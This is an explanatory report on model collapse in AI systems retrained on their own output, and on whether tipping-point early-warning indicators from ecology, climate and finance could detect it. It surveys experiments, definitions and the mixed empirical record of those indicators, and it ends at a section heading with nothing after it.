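# Early-warning signals for collapse in AI systems that learn from their own output

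## What is a recursive AI system, and what counts as collapse?

A recursive AI system is one whose later training data, rewards or inputs depend on its own earlier outputs. The usual example is a language model, a program that learns to predict the next word from a large body of text and can then write text itself. When some of that text is used to train the next version, the next version also learns its predecessor's errors. This loop can reduce a small distortion or amplify it. If it keeps amplifying the distortion, the system may lose diversity or accuracy in a way that feeds on itself and that ordinary continued training does not undo. This failure is usually called collapse. A newer question is whether anything measurable changes before the failure is obvious, and the answer depends a good deal on how one defines collapse.

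### The loops

The most studied recursive AI systems are models retrained on text that earlier models wrote. Developers either add this text on purpose, as synthetic data, or pick it up by accident when they collect training data from the web.

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from scores given to its own answers. A person, a program or a second model assigns the scores, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. An answer that the model no longer produces can't earn a reward, so the model's current outputs affect what it can learn next. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier theoretical work in which training on outputs selected using an external reward drives a model towards the highest-reward outputs and destroys its diversity.

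User feedback runs on a slower cycle. People rate a deployed model's replies, or keep using the ones they like, and the developer trains the next version on those reactions. The replies may also change what people expect, and so influence the feedback used to train later versions.

A loop can also run inside one conversation, without any training. A chatbot's earlier replies stay in the text the model processes before writing the next one, so later replies can build on an early mistake. Evidence on this loop is limited. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* reports that when models revise their own text, the gains usually stop within a few rounds, and that faulty reflection can entrench a wrong belief.

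Each of these loops has a gain, the factor by which a small deviation grows or shrinks in one pass. At a gain of 0.8, a deviation of 10 points shrinks to about 1 after ten passes; at 1.2, it grows to about 62. When the gain is just below 1, the system still recovers, but very slowly. The warning sign known as critical slowing down is based on this slow recovery.

### The vocabulary of warnings

A *generation* is one round of training a model on data that include the previous model's output. *Fresh data* come from outside the loop, such as from human writers. The *tail* of a distribution holds its rare words, facts or cases.

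*Entropy* measures how widely a model spreads probability over possible outputs. In bits, it is −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each output. Four equally likely words give 2 bits. If one of them takes 97% of the probability and the others 1% each, the entropy drops to about 0.24 bits, although all four words are still possible. *Perplexity* measures how badly a model predicts text it has not trained on, so lower is better. A perplexity of 20 means that the model's uncertainty about the next word is, on average, equivalent to a choice among 20 equally likely words.

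*Overt failure* is the point at which the usual performance measures clearly show the damage, judged by a threshold stated in advance. A *warning signal* is a quantity that is supposed to change before that point, and the *lead time* is the interval between the alarm and overt failure. In an invented trial with 20 runs that fail and 20 healthy controls, an alarm that comes before overt failure in 15 of the failing runs has a *detection rate* of 75%. If it also goes off in 2 of the controls, its *false-alarm rate* is 10%. A run that raises the alarm in generation 5 and fails overtly in generation 8 has a lead time of three generations. Both rates are needed to judge a signal, because an alarm that went off in every run would have a detection rate of 100% and a false-alarm rate of 100%.

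### How sampling alone removes rare words

The simplest recursive system is a list of word frequencies, with no neural network. Each new list is made by drawing *n* words at random from the current list and counting them. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) uses this case to isolate the error caused only by finite samples.

A word of probability *p* fails to appear in any one draw with probability 1 − *p*, and in all *n* draws with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For *p* = 0.001 and *n* = 1,000 that is 0.37, even though the expected number of appearances is one. The chance of vanishing in the same round is about 1 in 23,000 for a word ten times as common and 0.90 for a word ten times as rare. The loss is permanent, because the new list gives the missing word probability zero. A word that appears only once has the same 0.37 chance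 of vanishing in the next round. A word that starts at one in a thousand has about a 53% chance of having disappeared by the second generation, 73% by the fifth and 84% by the tenth.

Overall diversity behaves differently. Let *H* be the chance that two random draws from the list differ, so *H* = 1 − Σ p². Two draws from the new list pick the same one of its *n* sampled words with probability 1/*n*, and then they cannot differ. Otherwise they are equivalent to two independent draws from the old list, which differ with probability *H*. Expected diversity is therefore multiplied by 1 − 1/*n* each generation. With *n* = 1,000, it falls by 0.1% per generation and takes about 693 generations to halve.

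After ten generations, a measure of overall diversity has fallen by only 1%, but 84% of the words that began at a frequency of one in a thousand have disappeared. Anyone who monitors only that measure would see almost no change while most of the rare words are lost.

The same arithmetic describes genetic drift in biology. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (2026) equates the resampling step with the Wright–Fisher model, the standard account of how gene variants spread or die out by chance in a finite population. *Population genetics* (2024) derives the corresponding half-time for gene copies, and *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* (2024) draws the same parallel for word frequencies in language models. Eventually only one variant remains, and each variant's chance of being that one equals its starting frequency.

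Neural networks depart from this baseline because they smooth, meaning they assign some probability to items they have never seen. In the experiments of *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, smoothing made a recurrent and a feedforward network collapse more slowly than drift predicts, but it also preserved spurious variants. Measuring how full a network's tail is can therefore be misleading, because the tail can look well filled when its contents are wrong.

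### The 2024 experiment

Most of this work began with an article that Shumailov and colleagues published in *Nature* in July 2024. They define model collapse as a degenerative process in which generated data pollute the training set of the next generation of models. In *early* collapse, the model loses information about the tails of the original distribution. In *late* collapse, it converges to a distribution that bears little resemblance to the original, often with much less variance. Besides finite samples, they identify two other sources of error: models too simple for the data (such as a single bell curve fitted to data with two humps) and flaws in the learning procedure.

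Its main theorem concerns a bell curve refitted again and again to a fixed number of samples from its predecessor. The variance goes to zero with probability one, and the expected distance from the original distribution grows without limit. The theorem assumes that each generation learns only from the latest model's output, with no older and no fresh data. (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2025), in *Author Correction*, fixed the line of notation that states this assumption; the results stand.)

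For the language experiment, the team started with OPT-125m, a small pretrained model from Meta with 125 million parameters. They fine-tuned it (trained it further) on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia text, which lowered its perplexity on the original task from 115 to 34. The team then cut the training text into blocks of 64 tokens (words or pieces of words), had the model predict the next 64 tokens after each block, and combined the predictions into an artificial dataset of the same size. They trained the next generation on that dataset and repeated the process for up to nine generations, in five runs with different random seeds.

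In one version, the later generations trained for five epochs, or passes through the data, and received no original text. The article reports the resulting loss as "from 20 to 28 perplexity points", an ambiguous phrase that is hard to reconcile with the starting value of 34. In the other version, each generation trained for ten epochs and also received a random 10% of the original data points, and performance degraded only slightly. Because the number of epochs also differed, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the original data.

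The published text samples are more dramatic than the averages. Given a passage on medieval church towers, the generation 0 model continued with Revival architecture, generation 5 with a long list of languages, and generation 9 with jackrabbits of various tail colours. Over the generations, the output shifted towards sequences to which the original model assigned high probability, but later models also generated a longer tail of sequences that the original would never have produced. The team penalised repeated phrases to rule out repetition as the cause, and perplexity doubled compared with the original.

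Two features of the design limit what one can conclude. The prompts came from the original Wikipedia text, so human writing stayed in the loop even when the training set contained none. The team also generated text by beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations and so trims the tail of the distribution even without sampling error. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists less conservative text generation among the simplest ways to keep a loop stable. The experiment demonstrates degradation in a small fine-tuned model under these conditions, but it does not measure how fast sampling error alone would cause it.

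### Replacing old data or accumulating it

Developers normally keep their human-written text when a new model is ready. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) tested whether this matters. They trained language models of 9 to 125 million parameters from scratch on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories, and had each model write a new dataset of the same size. The new stories either replaced the old ones or were added to them. Test error rose from generation to generation when the old stories were replaced, and stayed level or fell when they were kept, for every model size and sampling setting they tried. With replacement, more conservative sampling made the error rise faster.

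Accumulation also enlarges the training set, which could explain the benefit, so the team ran a control in which the purely synthetic set grew to the same size. Performance still degraded, though more slowly. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generated the "real" data, so the experiment measures drift from a starting distribution rather than from human writing.

Linear regression shows why accumulation helps. Suppose that each generation fits a linear model to *T* labelled examples with *d* input dimensions and noise variance σ², and then produces the labels for the next. Under replacement, every generation adds a full dose of new noise, and after *k* generations the expected test error is

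σ²d / (T − d − 1) × k.

When data accumulate, the batch from generation *i* makes up only 1/*i* of the pool, so its contribution to the squared error is scaled by 1/*i*². After *k* generations, the error is multiplied by 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*k*², which never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.64), instead of by *k*. After ten generations, the error is ten times its initial value if data are replaced and 1.55 times if they accumulate. *Context Collapse* (2026) extends this contrast from averages to individual runs of linear regression, where the error diverges with probability one if data are replaced and stays finite in the limit with probability one if they accumulate.

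Results were less consistent outside language models. Under replacement, a diffusion model for the shapes of molecules got worse in the first synthetic generation but hardly any worse after that. An image model trained on faces degraded under accumulation, though much more slowly than under replacement. Its later faces kept major features such as gender but no longer seemed to include glasses and accessories. Losing these rarer features is tail loss, even though the model had avoided collapse by the criterion of bounded error.

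In a middle case, probably closer to practice, data accumulate but each model trains on a sample of fixed size. The evidence here is a 2024 study by Kazdan and colleagues, and two papers describe its results differently. *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It* (2026) describes slow and gradual degradation, whereas a position paper that Kazdan co-wrote describes a test loss that appears to stabilise.

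### Eight meanings of one term

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, annotated 28 publications by hand and found eight definitions of model collapse. Some define it as a catastrophic rise, any rise, or unbounded growth in average error on real data. Others concern the distribution of the output: variance vanishes, whole clusters of data disappear or blur together, the tail disappears, or invented material appears. One concerns scaling, and defines collapse as the point when additional data no longer improve the model at the expected rate.

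The choice among them has reversed the verdict on identical results. In an experiment by Alemohammad and colleagues, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. They called this collapse, since error had risen. Gerstgrasser's team cited the same curve as evidence that accumulation avoids collapse, since error had stopped rising. Schaeffer and colleagues reread the OPT-125m result in the same spirit, from its 2023 preprint. Perplexity there first rose, then fell back and settled about 12.5% to 50% above the first model's level. By their reckoning this is not collapse in the sense of unbounded error, of merging clusters or of a lost tail, and qualifies only because later generations produced text foreign to the original model. (It would also qualify under the strictest definition, any rise in error at all.)

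They examine the bell-curve theorem just as closely. The expected distance from the original grows without limit because the mean drifts randomly, and the shrinking variance adds nothing to that growth. Losing the tails is a separate effect, so the theorem doesn't prove that it causes error to grow without limit.

They predict that average error will not explode in models trained on accumulating data, but that some tail data will be lost, though it is unclear how much or how fast. Part of their argument rests on timescales. In the word-list model, the expected time to total collapse is proportional to the sample size times the entropy of the starting distribution. With about a quadrillion tokens of public text, by their estimate, developers could train trillions of models before noticing anything. That figure applies to the end state, in which only one word is left, so it offers little reassurance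 about rare words, which disappear first. Schaeffer and Koyejo co-wrote both the position paper and the accumulation study that it favours.

*A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025), however, cites a result by Dohmatob and colleagues that collapse persists even when real and synthetic data are mixed. The conflict is again partly about definitions. Dohmatob's group counts a lasting disadvantage relative to purely real data as collapse, and a bounded error can be a lasting disadvantage.

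### How much fresh or verified data a loop needs

Accumulation caps the damage but does not repair it. Repair requires new information, and recent theoretical work has tried to determine how much. In *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, Turgeman and Tirer (2026) study a bell curve refitted to a growing pool of real and synthetic samples that are not labelled as either. For each round, they multiply the real share of the new batch by that batch's weight in the whole pool. The estimates converge to the truth if and only if the sum of these products over all rounds is infinite. Any constant real share above zero is therefore enough. With batches of equal size, the estimates still converge if the real share declines like 1/log *t* over the rounds *t*, but not if it declines like 1/√*t*.

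Convergence in the limit may be of little use to a developer who trains ten generations. The estimate of the mean improves at the best possible rate as long as less than half of each batch is synthetic, and more slowly when more than half is. With equal batches that are 90% synthetic, the recursion implies that the squared error falls roughly as *t* to the power −0.2, so halving it takes about 32 times as many rounds.

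Jangjoo (2025), in *Lost in Retraining*, reaches a still more optimistic conclusion for exponential families, a broad class of statistical models: a single data point from outside may be enough to prevent collapse, and so may regularisation or an estimation method that builds in prior assumptions. Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Model Collapse*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. Their model chooses among *N* possible outcomes, and its sampling settings distort the distribution a little in every round, so fresh data must counter a steady push as well as random noise. Their measure of error also does not shrink merely because there are many outcomes. To keep the error at the order of 1/*N* without further knowledge of the distribution, they suggest a ratio of human to synthetic data that grows slightly faster than *N* to the power 2.5. For a vocabulary of 50,000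 words, ignoring constants, that is more than 500 billion human-written words for each synthetic one. No developer could meet that ratio, but the theorem gives only a sufficient condition for stability, so a loop that violates it may still be stable.

*A Theoretical Perspective* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) falls between these positions. It proves that a constant proportion of real data ensures convergence for transformers (the architecture of current language models) that learn from examples in their prompt. How much synthetic data is safe evidently depends on the model class, how the text is generated and how much error one is willing to accept, so a percentage from one experiment is a poor guide to another system. The synthetic share is also not always the right thing to measure. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) analyses networks of models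 that learn from one another and finds that a model can train only on synthetic data without collapsing, provided its supplier is anchored to stable sources.

The alternative to fresh text is verification, in which a person or program checks the synthetic data and discards the bad items, bringing outside information into the loop. *Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng, 2025) found that even imperfect verifiers can prevent collapse, in tasks as different as computing matrix eigenvalues and summarising news. Yi and colleagues trained an image model on 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it for 40 rounds on its own output. The digits became sharper with a verifier and degraded badly without one. But their theory shows that, in linear regression, the model converges in the long run to what the verifier treats as correct, and if that is biased, the early gains level off or reverse. Such a loop would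 look healthy throughout if judged by the verifier's standard.

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training* that error grows exponentially unless there is enough real data. They also prove that filtering outputs by the model's own confidence can prevent collapse even in fully synthetic training. This guarantee is a bound on error. Whether the tail survives is a separate question, because a filter that keeps the outputs the model is confident about would seem to favour common outputs over rare ones.

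### A failure that does not depend on the signal

*Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) notes that the field has no general definition of collapse. This is a practical problem for warning signals, because lead time can't be measured unless the failure has a date. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) proposes defining collapse as the case where the probability that a single run ends up at least some fixed distance from the truth tends to one as the number of generations goes to infinity. This is more useful than an average over many runs, since developers of large models carry out only one, but a limit over infinitely many generations doesn't supply a date. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) is closer to what a test requires, because it counts a run as failed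 when the model's coverage of a specified rare core drops below a set fraction of its original share within a stated number of generations.

Failure must also be measured separately from the warning signal. Suppose the warning is a fall in entropy and collapse means entropy below some floor. Steadily declining entropy passes every alarm level above the floor before reaching it, so the detection rate is 100% by construction and we learn nothing about whether the model got worse at anything. Perplexity on human-written text or accuracy on rare facts could serve as the independent measure, if the experimenter fixes the threshold before looking at the runs. In the OPT-125m experiment, on Schaeffer's reading, perplexity settled 12.5% to 50% above its starting level. Every run therefore failed if overt failure means a lasting rise of 10%, and an early alarm counts as a detection, but with a threshold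 of 60% no run failed and every such alarm is false.

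## How can a system show that it is near a tipping point?

In ecology and climate science, the best-known candidate for a warning signal is critical slowing down. As a system approaches certain tipping points (thresholds beyond which it moves by itself to a different state), it recovers more and more slowly from small disturbances. In principle, researchers can detect this from a series of measurements without knowing the governing equations or where the threshold is.

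### Slow recovery in numbers

Let *x* be a system's deviation from its normal state. At each step a fraction *a* of the deviation remains, and a new random disturbance comes on top:

*x*(*t* + 1) = *a* · *x*(*t*) + noise.

The fraction *a* is the gain of the previous section.

Suppose that the disturbances are independent of one another and have variance σ². The covariance of two successive measurements is then *a* times the variance of *x*, so their correlation, the lag-1 autocorrelation, is simply *a*. As for the variance *V*, each step shrinks the contribution of the old deviation to *a*²*V* and adds σ². Once the system has settled, *V* = *a*²*V* + σ², which gives

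*V* = σ² / (1 − *a*²).

With σ² = 1, the formulas give these values:

| Lag-1 autocorrelation (*a*) | Variance | Standard deviation | Steps for a deviation to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.15 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 2.29 | 6.6 |
| 0.99 | 50.3 | 7.09 | 69 |

As *a* rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the autocorrelation changes little, while the variance grows almost tenfold. Variance alone is not enough to identify slower recovery, however, because it also rises when the disturbances get stronger. Doubling the size of the disturbances quadruples the variance at any value of *a* but doesn't change the autocorrelation. A rise in both indicators therefore points to slower recovery, while a rise in variance alone points to stronger disturbances.

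Autocorrelation also depends on how often the system is measured. In *From trends to optimized forecasts*, an overview of early warnings for tipping events, Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues (2026) start from a system that recovers continuously at a rate α. Measurements taken at intervals of Δ then have a lag-1 autocorrelation of e^(−αΔ). If α is 1 per day, the autocorrelation is 0.37 between daily measurements and 0.001 between weekly ones. If the recovery rate halves, the daily autocorrelation rises to 0.61, but the weekly one rises only to 0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero in a short record. The estimate is noisy even with a suitable interval. With 100 measurements, an autocorrelation near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.09, so an apparent rise from 0.5 to 0.6 could easily be chance.

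Most real systems also have several quantities that recover at different speeds, and the one that is slowing down may contribute little to the measurement. For example, a measurement might add a fast component with *a* fixed at 0.5 to one tenth of a slow component, each with its own noise of variance 1. As the slow component's autocorrelation rises from 0.5 to 0.9 and then 0.99, the measurement's autocorrelation rises from 0.50 to only 0.52 and then 0.63. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) analyses three simple systems with several dimensions and finds the same kind of delay, in which the classical indicators may appear only very close to the threshold even though the tipping mechanism is unchanged.

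### Why an abrupt jump can have a gradual warning

The standard tipping point in this literature is the fold, and its usual illustration is a shallow lake. As nutrients accumulate, the water stays clear until a threshold, then turns murky with algae, and it does not clear again when the nutrients fall back to their earlier level. The simplest equation with this behaviour is

d*x*/d*t* = *m* − *x*²,

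where *m* is the remaining safety margin. While *m* is positive, the system has a stable resting state at *x* = √*m* and an unstable one at *x* = −√*m*. The unstable state marks the point of no return: below it, *x* runs away. As *m* shrinks, the two states approach each other, and at *m* = 0 they merge and vanish. From then on there is nowhere to rest, and the system jumps.

The system loses stability gradually before the sudden jump. A small deviation from the stable state decays at a rate of 2√*m*, which falls from 2 at *m* = 1 to 1 at *m* = 0.25 and 0.2 at *m* = 0.01, and reaches zero exactly where the stable state disappears. At the same three values of *m*, the autocorrelation between measurements taken half a time unit apart rises from 0.37 to 0.61 and then to 0.90. A common picture is a ball in a valley whose floor flattens before one side gives way, so that the ball takes longer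 and longer to roll back after a push.

Because of the square root, much of the warning also comes late. Three quarters of the margin are gone by the time the recovery rate has halved. But the square of the recovery rate is 4*m*, so it falls in a straight line if the margin shrinks steadily, and one could extend that line to estimate when it will reach zero. Du Plessis and colleagues warn that such extrapolation can fail if the pressure on the system changes speed or reverses, if a different component becomes the slowest one, or if the system is still too far from the threshold for the simple equation to hold.

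Slowing down does not show what kind of change lies ahead, either. Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026), in *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, analysed three models of honeybee colonies. As the death rate of foraging bees rises, the healthy colony size shrinks continuously to zero, and recovery also slows as it does. Theory links slowing to a loss of stability, which can end in a catastrophe or in a fairly gentle decline.

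### Three routes to tipping

A system can also tip without first losing stability. In *Tipping points in open systems*, Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues (2011) distinguish three tipping mechanisms and reproduce all three in a simple model of the global climate.

In bifurcation tipping, conditions change slowly until the system's stable state loses its stability, as in the fold. Critical slowing down is a warning sign of this kind of tipping. It requires conditions to change much more slowly than the system recovers from disturbances. Otherwise the system never settles enough for its fluctuations to reflect its stability.

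In noise-induced tipping, one or more random disturbances push the system past the point of no return while conditions stay the same. In the fold equation with *m* = 1, the stable and unstable states are a distance of 2 apart, and a large enough disturbance can carry the system across even though its recovery has not slowed. Neither indicator is then expected to rise beforehand. In practice the first two routes mix. At *m* = 0.25 the distance is only 1, so noise may tip the system well before it reaches the threshold. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* describes the result as a race against the clock, since the warning may need more data than the system has time left to produce.

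Rate-induced tipping is the least intuitive of the three. Conditions change too fast for the system to follow, even though it would be stable under any of them if they stood still. Ashwin and colleagues use the equation

d*x*/d*t* = (*x* + λ)² − μ,

in which μ is constant and λ rises at a steady rate *r*. For any fixed λ there is a stable state at *x* = −λ − √μ, with a recovery rate of 2√μ whatever the value of λ. When λ moves, the stable state moves too, and *x* has to chase it. If *r* is below μ, a system that starts close enough to the stable state follows at a constant distance. If *r* is above μ, it falls ever further behind and escapes. With μ = 1, a system at rest can keep up with a rate of 0.9 but not with 1.1. Someone who tested the stability of the resting state at each value of λ would find it perfectly sound throughout.

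The classical signals can therefore anticipate the first route, and only under conditions. Du Plessis and colleagues list four of them:

- the system passes slowly through a threshold where a stable state loses its stability;
- the noise is simple and weak;
- there are enough good measurements at a high enough frequency;
- the system is near enough to the threshold for the simple equations to apply, and the pressure on it changes slowly and in a consistent direction.

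They add that it is often unclear how to check whether a system meets these conditions. When change is fast, a warning requires other information, such as the expected course of the pressure and a model of where the boundary between outcomes lies. The next section discusses whether models trained on their own output meet the four conditions.

### Computing the indicators

The usual method comes from *Methods for Detecting Early Warnings of Critical Transitions in Time Series* (Dakos, Carpenter and colleagues, 2012). They demonstrated it on simulated data because few real records contain a transition that is clearly of the right type. Their main example is a resource, such as grass, under increasing grazing. Over 1,000 time steps, they raised the grazing rate from 1 to about 2.68. The rate passed the threshold of 2.604 at around step 956, and the resource collapsed at around step 970.

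The measurements must be evenly spaced, and closer together than the time the system needs to recover. They must then be detrended, because a slow drift in the average makes neighbouring values similar and so produces autocorrelation unrelated to recovery. Dakos and colleagues detrended their series by subtracting a smooth curve from it. A curve that follows the data too closely would also remove the slow fluctuations that carry the signal.

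The autocorrelation and the standard deviation were then computed in a rolling window. The window started with the first 485 points, half of the record before the collapse, and moved forward one point at a time. A longer window gives steadier estimates but fewer of them in which to see a trend.

The last step is to test for that trend, usually with Kendall's τ. This statistic compares every pair of values in the indicator series and subtracts the share of pairs that fall over time from the share that rise. It is 1 for an indicator that always rises and −1 for one that always falls. In the grazing example, τ for autocorrelation was 0.944, so the later value was higher in about 97% of pairs.

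A value this high is weaker evidence than it looks, because two neighbouring windows share all but one of their 485 points. Even a system that isn't changing can therefore produce long, smooth runs in one direction. A standard significance test assumes independent values, so it would give far too many false positives. Dakos and colleagues instead generated 1,000 artificial series from a statistical model with no approaching transition, computed τ for each one, and checked how often it was at least as high as in the real series. They also repeated the analysis with other window lengths and amounts of smoothing. The choice of artificial series is open to dispute, and Du Plessis and colleagues review several methods that preserve different features of the data.

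The analysis in the example used data up to step 970, the moment of collapse, but someone monitoring a live system does not know in advance when collapse will happen. Live monitoring commonly uses an expanding window instead, adding each new measurement as it arrives and raising an alarm when an indicator crosses a preset level.

### Other signals

Skewness measures how lopsided a distribution is. Near a fold, the pull back to normal is weaker on the side facing the point of no return, so the system spends more time there and its fluctuations become asymmetric. The direction of the skew depends on whether the new state lies above or below the old one. In the grazing example, skewness fell as expected, but irregularly (τ = −0.475).

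A noisier system may jump back and forth between two states before it settles in the new one. This flickering also raises the variance. The system has already begun to enter the other state by then, so flickering is not strictly a forecast. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, a 2026 review, describes lake sediments that recorded such swings between clear and murky water years before the lake turned murky for good.

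Spatial signals are useful when there are a few detailed maps but no long record. If every patch of a landscape recovers more slowly, neighbouring patches have more time to influence one another and become more alike. *Early Warning Signals of Ecological Transitions* explains in its survey of methods for spatial patterns that a rise in the correlation between neighbours can then be used in place of a rise in autocorrelation over time.

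In the newest approach, a neural network learns its own indicators of tipping. Researchers simulate thousands of systems, some of which tip, and train the network to predict which ones will from the earlier part of each time series. Bury and colleagues published an influential version in 2021, and *Deep learning for predicting the occurrence of tipping points* (2024) is part of the later work. These classifiers can detect patterns that variance and autocorrelation miss. Du Plessis and colleagues note that they may give earlier warnings but are still prone to false alarms, especially on systems unlike those in their training data. A classifier may also report a 100% probability of tipping well in advance, and it is unclear what that number means if the pressure on the system could still ease.

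### The record in experiments and in past climate

Support for the theory is strongest where experimenters control the pressure on the system. Dakos and colleagues cite laboratory zooplankton populations that became more variable in size before they died out, and measurements of slower recovery in chemical reactions, lasers and plankton. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* describes an experiment in Wisconsin in which Carpenter and colleagues gradually increased the pressure from predatory fish in a whole lake until its food web reorganised. Both variance and autocorrelation rose as the lake approached that change. Each of these cases is close to what the theory describes, a slow push towards a threshold that the researchers had reason to expect.

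Some of the early evidence from outside the laboratory came from reconstructions of past climate, in which autocorrelation increased before several ancient climate shifts. However, Ashwin and colleagues note that Ditlevsen and Johnsen questioned whether rising autocorrelation is a reliable warning, and that noise alone can tip a system with no threshold involved.

Du Plessis and colleagues argue that a forecast of future climate tipping at some unspecified time is untestable, so a warning has to name a period. Where noise is the main threat, one can also estimate the probability of tipping by simulation instead of looking for trends. They describe one such estimate, from a simplified model of the Atlantic overturning circulation, the currents that carry warm water north. It put the probability of a partial collapse within 100 years at 0.15. The accuracy of this estimate depends on the model,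 but the method does not require the system to slow down first.

### The record in ecological monitoring

Results are much weaker when researchers apply the indicators to ordinary monitoring data. In *Do early warning indicators consistently predict non-linear change in long-term ecological data?*, Burthe, Henrys and colleagues (2016) examined 126 series, averaging 39 years, on the abundance of 55 groups of organisms, from plankton to seabirds, in lakes and the North Sea. They looked for turning points, where a population's long-term trend changed, and counted a warning as correct if the indicator had changed within the ten years before.

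Of the 170 cases for variance, 9% were correct warnings, 53% were alarms without a turning point and 38% were turning points without an alarm. Autocorrelation did little better, with 13%, 47% and 40% of 152 cases. These percentages are shares of all cases, not the detection and false-alarm rates defined earlier. They imply that variance warned of about one in five turning points, and that about one in seven variance alarms came before a turning point. When the team compared the timing with randomly placed turning points, only two series showed a link stronger than chance.

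The result is strong evidence against the hope that one can run the indicators on any long record and get useful warnings. It is not a fair test of the theory, because a turning point in the study could be a population that stopped growing or one that began to recover, and many such changes involve no loss of stability.

O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, tried to separate the two questions. They first classified what had happened to the plankton in nine well-studied lakes. They counted a change as a critical transition only if it was abrupt both over time and in relation to the environment, the community showed two distinct states, and there were signs that the change did not simply reverse. Only four of the 18 communities (plant and animal plankton in each lake) met these criteria, and several well-known lake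 shifts did not.

The team then tested the indicators on 44 series that led up to a transition and 242 that did not. To favor the methods, they chose the detrending that worked best on the lakes known to have tipped. The best approach combined several series from one lake in an expanding window, and classified them correctly with a probability of 0.59 on monthly data and 0.71 on yearly data. The classical method, which uses single series in a rolling window, scored 0.29 on yearly data. The 95% intervals of all three figures include 0.5, the value expected by chance. The study had too few separate transitions to establish a modest advantage over chance, even if one existed.

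Short records are part of the explanation. The median series covered 17 years, so half of it contains eight or nine annual values. An autocorrelation of 0.5 estimated from that few values has a standard error of about 0.3.

The same study also tested EWSNet, a classifier trained on simulated transitions. One version detected 92% of the monthly series that led to a transition, but raised false alarms in 80% of the controls, which did not. A second version, which differed only in how its training data had been scaled, detected 12% of the transitions and raised false alarms in 23% of the controls. Subtracting the false-alarm rate from the detection rate gives a score of 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect classifier. The first version scores 0.12 and the second −0.11. The change in scaling mostly affected how often the classifier raised an alarm, and had little effect on how well it distinguished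 transitions from controls. EWSNet's developers recommend tuning it to each lake, which O'Brien and colleagues did not do, so a tuned version might do better.

By then some of the field's founders had lowered their expectations. Wageningen University's magazine, Resource (2017), reported that the ecologist Marten Scheffer thinks shifts are impossible to predict because chance plays a part in them. To avoid misunderstandings, his group had begun to use the term "indicators of resilience" instead of "early warning signals".

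Proverbio and colleagues used models of honeybee colonies to show that a dying colony should recover more slowly from disturbances. They then simulated how much data it would take to detect this slowing. In series of 10,000 days, the indicators became significant after about 1,600 days, or more than four years. In one-year series, they gave no lasting signal at any sampling interval.

For the field test, the team used temperature records from ten hives in northern Italy in 2018. Five had heavy infestations of a parasitic mite and later collapsed, and the other five received treatment and survived. The team scored each indicator by what amounts to the probability that a randomly chosen collapsing hive shows a stronger signal than a randomly chosen survivor. On daily averages and readings taken every 20 minutes, variance scored 0.32 and 0.53 respectively, and autocorrelation scored 0.48 and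 0.38. A plain decline in average temperature scored higher, at 0.57 and 0.66, though with ten hives none of these numbers is precise.

Variance and autocorrelation rose in many of the collapsing hives, as the theory predicts, but they often rose in the healthy ones too. Proverbio and colleagues also set an alarm on the best indicator, average temperature, with a threshold chosen on the same data. With daily averages, the alarm went off in three of the five collapsing hives and in all five survivors. With 20-minute readings, it went off in all ten. They see some value in the timing, because the alarms in healthy hives tended to come closer to the autumn drop in temperature. But they had no exact dates of collapse, so they could not measure lead times. Temperature was also an imperfect proxy for colony strength, and its fluctuations were strongly correlated over time, which violates the assumption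 of simple noise.

### Financial crashes

Stock markets have long daily records and well-dated failures, so they avoid some of these problems. Guttal, Raghavendra and colleagues (2016), in *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical*, studied three American and two European indices. For the Dow Jones index, they examined the crashes of 1929, 1987, 2000 and 2008, using a rolling window of 500 trading days and a trend test over the 250 days before each crash. Variance rose strongly every time, but autocorrelation showed a weak trend or none. Results for the other indices were similar, although the statistical support was weaker for some.

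The formula for the variance offers an explanation, because if *a* stays the same and the variance rises, the noise must have grown. Guttal and colleagues simulated a system with two stable states, kept it far from its threshold and gradually strengthened the random shocks until it tipped. Variance rose beforehand and autocorrelation did not, as in the markets. They conclude that crashes are probably noise-induced. If so, there is no critical slowing down to detect, but rising variance can still be a warning, even though it was first proposed as a sign of critical slowing down. The match with a simple model doesn't prove that markets work this way, but it counts against the popular idea that they slow down before a crash.

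Rising variance had a mixed record as an alarm. Over 115 years of Dow Jones data, the team found 16 periods in which τ exceeded 0.9 for both variance and a related measure of variability. Five came before major crashes, four before smaller crises such as the 1973 oil shock, and seven before neither. By this count, all four major crashes had a warning, but nearly half of the alarms were false.

The lead times, which range from three months to five years, are harder to accept. One of the nine successes is a signal that lasted from June 1926 to May 1927. Guttal and colleagues say it gave early warning of the crash of October 1929, although the signal ended more than two years before the crash.

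## Does tipping-point theory apply to models trained on their own output?

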